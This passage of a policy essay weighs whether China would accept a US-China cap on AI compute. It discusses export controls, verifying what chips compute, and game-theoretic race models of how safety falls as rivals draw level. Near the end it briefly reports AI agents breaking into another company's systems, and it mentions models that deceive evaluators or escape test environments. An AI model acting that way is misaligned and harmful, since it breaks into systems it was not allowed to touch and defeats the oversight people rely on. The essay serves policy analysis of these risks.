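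Washington has been adding controls rather than offering to remove them. Its November rule restricts the compute that Chinese companies rent, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* explains that the rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. These controls could in principle be part of a bargain. But China would keep any chips already delivered if it later left the treaty, so the United States would probably want to release chips in stages.

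### Better algorithms and inspections

A compute ceiling becomes looser as researchers find ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations, whereas a warhead ceiling keeps roughly the same meaning for decades. If the computation required halved every year, a training run at the ceiling would, after three years, produce a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computation. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling or also restrict research, as MIRI's draft would, though satellites could not verify the research limits.

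Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so under a cap on training runs the leader could use its spare chips to find more of them. An equal ceiling on each country's total compute would remove that advantage. Chinese developers have had to learn to manage with fewer chips, which might give them an edge if everyone had to do the same. If China believed this, it would have another reason to prefer an equal ceiling before it caught up.

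Large data centres are easier to find than stored warheads, but inspectors who can count the chips in one may not know what the chips are calculating. A developer might split a forbidden training run between sites or describe it as ordinary work for customers. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reviews methods that each country could use alone or with the other's help, mainly to explain to supporters of a slowdown how hard it would be.

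Inspections of data centres would raise a weaker form of China's old fear that inspectors would expose its missiles to attack. The owner of a data centre has less reason to hide it, unless sabotage becomes a serious threat. Inspectors could do more harm by stealing a finished model or the methods used to train it.

Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators much closer access. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but no independent evaluator has a continuing right to work inside a laboratory. China's official safety framework advises developers to check safety during training but does not require it. Beijing could extend its own inspections fairly easily, but letting in foreign evaluators would be much harder, whatever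 the size of the compute gap.

### What race models predict when rivals draw level

Game theorists have modelled how much danger competitors will accept to win a technology race. Their models show how that danger might change as rivals draw level, which affects how much each side would gain from an agreement. The models do not include treaties about compute, so they cannot directly predict whether China would sign one.

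*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

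Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two teams. At the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The leader wins, but unless *Δ* is larger than *e*, the enmity between the teams, it has to cut its safety to *Δ*/*e*. If it were any more careful, the other team would gain by taking fewer precautions and overtaking it. With a lead larger than *e*, it can be completely safe. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.5 means a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.1 the chance is 90 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the lead disappears.

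Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities drawn from 0 to 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The chance is 33 per cent if each knows only its own and 42 per cent if each knows both. Inspectors who reported how close two rivals were, without any agreement to limit them, might therefore make disaster more likely. With less enmity, though, the race can be safer when each team knows both capabilities than when it knows only its own.

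The payoffs in this model also show how much each team would gain from an enforceable agreement to be completely safe. At maximum enmity, a team that is 0.5 behind gains nothing by signing, because the leader would still win. If the teams are level, each can expect a payoff of 0 without the agreement and 0.5 with it, since each would have an even chance of winning safely. This fits the catch-up forecast quite well. But either of two level teams could win outright by secretly cutting its precautions slightly, so they would need very good inspections.

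Lower enmity would make the trailing team readier to sign even before it caught up. If *e* were 0.5 and the leader were ahead by 0.2, signing would raise the trailing team's expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.5. In this model, the trailing team's willingness to sign depends on both the gap and political relations.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a technology race between two states. Each state's knowledge has three levels and grows by chance over time. In every period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can make, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state at the third level can use the technology without risk. Losing is bad in this model, but always less bad than a disaster.

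Suppose one state is at the second level and the other is still at the first, with only a basic version of the technology that it does not understand well. In one of the paper's numerical examples, using this version carries an 11 per cent chance of disaster. If the state behind caught up, it could use an equally powerful version with only a 1 per cent chance. A desperate state may therefore become more careful as it catches up, because it no longer has to take the larger risk.

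Whether a tie is safer than a gap depends on enmity multiplied by "low-tech performance", Stafford and colleagues' term for roughly how good the basic version is at winning. When the product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. In a middle range, the laggard does not try to win while behind, so the danger rises when it catches up. When the product is high, the laggard takes risks while behind, and the danger falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues prove this only under certain conditions, such as a low risk from the basic version, but their calculations suggest it holds more widely.

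The two models can therefore predict opposite effects from a close race. In the 2013 model, the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead of a close rival, while in the later one both can wait for safer technology. Under the later model, a narrower gap between China and the United States could be safer if relations were very bad and China already had fairly capable AI, and both conditions are plausible. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* is better evidence about when states take risks than about when they accept limits.

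Both models concern what countries can do with AI rather than how many chips they have. Chinese AI systems are only months behind American ones, so the race may already be close despite the wide compute gap. A cap that equalised compute might make it even closer. If the cap also limited how capable either country's AI could become, the two would have less to race for, but neither model tests this.

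*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence about how people behave when they are behind. Participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. This fits the idea of a frustrated laggard, but the participants had no parliament, army or chip industry to consider, and the study did not test whether they would accept a cap.

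### Whether fear of accidents matters more than the gap

The United States has not offered China an equal compute ceiling, so there is no direct evidence of how China would respond to one. China's objections to export controls and to Amodei's slowdown are weak evidence of how it would respond, or of whether it would change its mind as the gap narrowed.

Some specialists think China's willingness to accept a cap depends mainly on how dangerous Beijing considers AI. Chan writes that American companies expect AI systems to start improving themselves very fast, perhaps soon. Chinese companies are also working on systems that improve themselves, but they have less compute and think such rapid improvement is a long way off. He asks why they would agree to slow down when they see no imminent crisis and are trying to catch up.

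If he is right, a narrower gap could make China more willing to accept a cap for a reason unrelated to status or fairness. With more compute, Chinese developers might see the same alarming behaviour in their systems that American developers have seen in theirs, and start to fear it. They might equally become more excited about what their systems could do, as many American developers have. Nuclear weapons are not a good parallel here, because China did not need a large arsenal to learn that a nuclear war would be terrible.

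American accidents may frighten Beijing before it catches up in compute. Chan notes that Chinese state media widely covered the July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Xi spoke of "loss of control" that month, and a senior cybersecurity official later cited the American incidents when warning of "extreme loss of control". Poe Zhao points out that China's safety framework now covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments. The two governments are starting to share some worries while the compute gap is still wide.

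The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argues that talks on slowing AI require mutual self-interest rather than trust. Chan also thinks self-interest could bring the two countries together, but he would begin with something simpler than a treaty. He wants each government to acknowledge how the other sees the risks, then look for threats they share, such as terrorists using AI or systems that hack companies without permission. Wu Riqiang similarly hopes that China will come to see preventing nuclear accidents as a common interest.

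The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that a shared fear would be enough to make China accept a cap. China joined the other nuclear powers in declaring that nobody could win a nuclear war, then added about 270 warheads in the next four years. It could likewise sincerely agree that AI must remain under human control and still keep building data centres.
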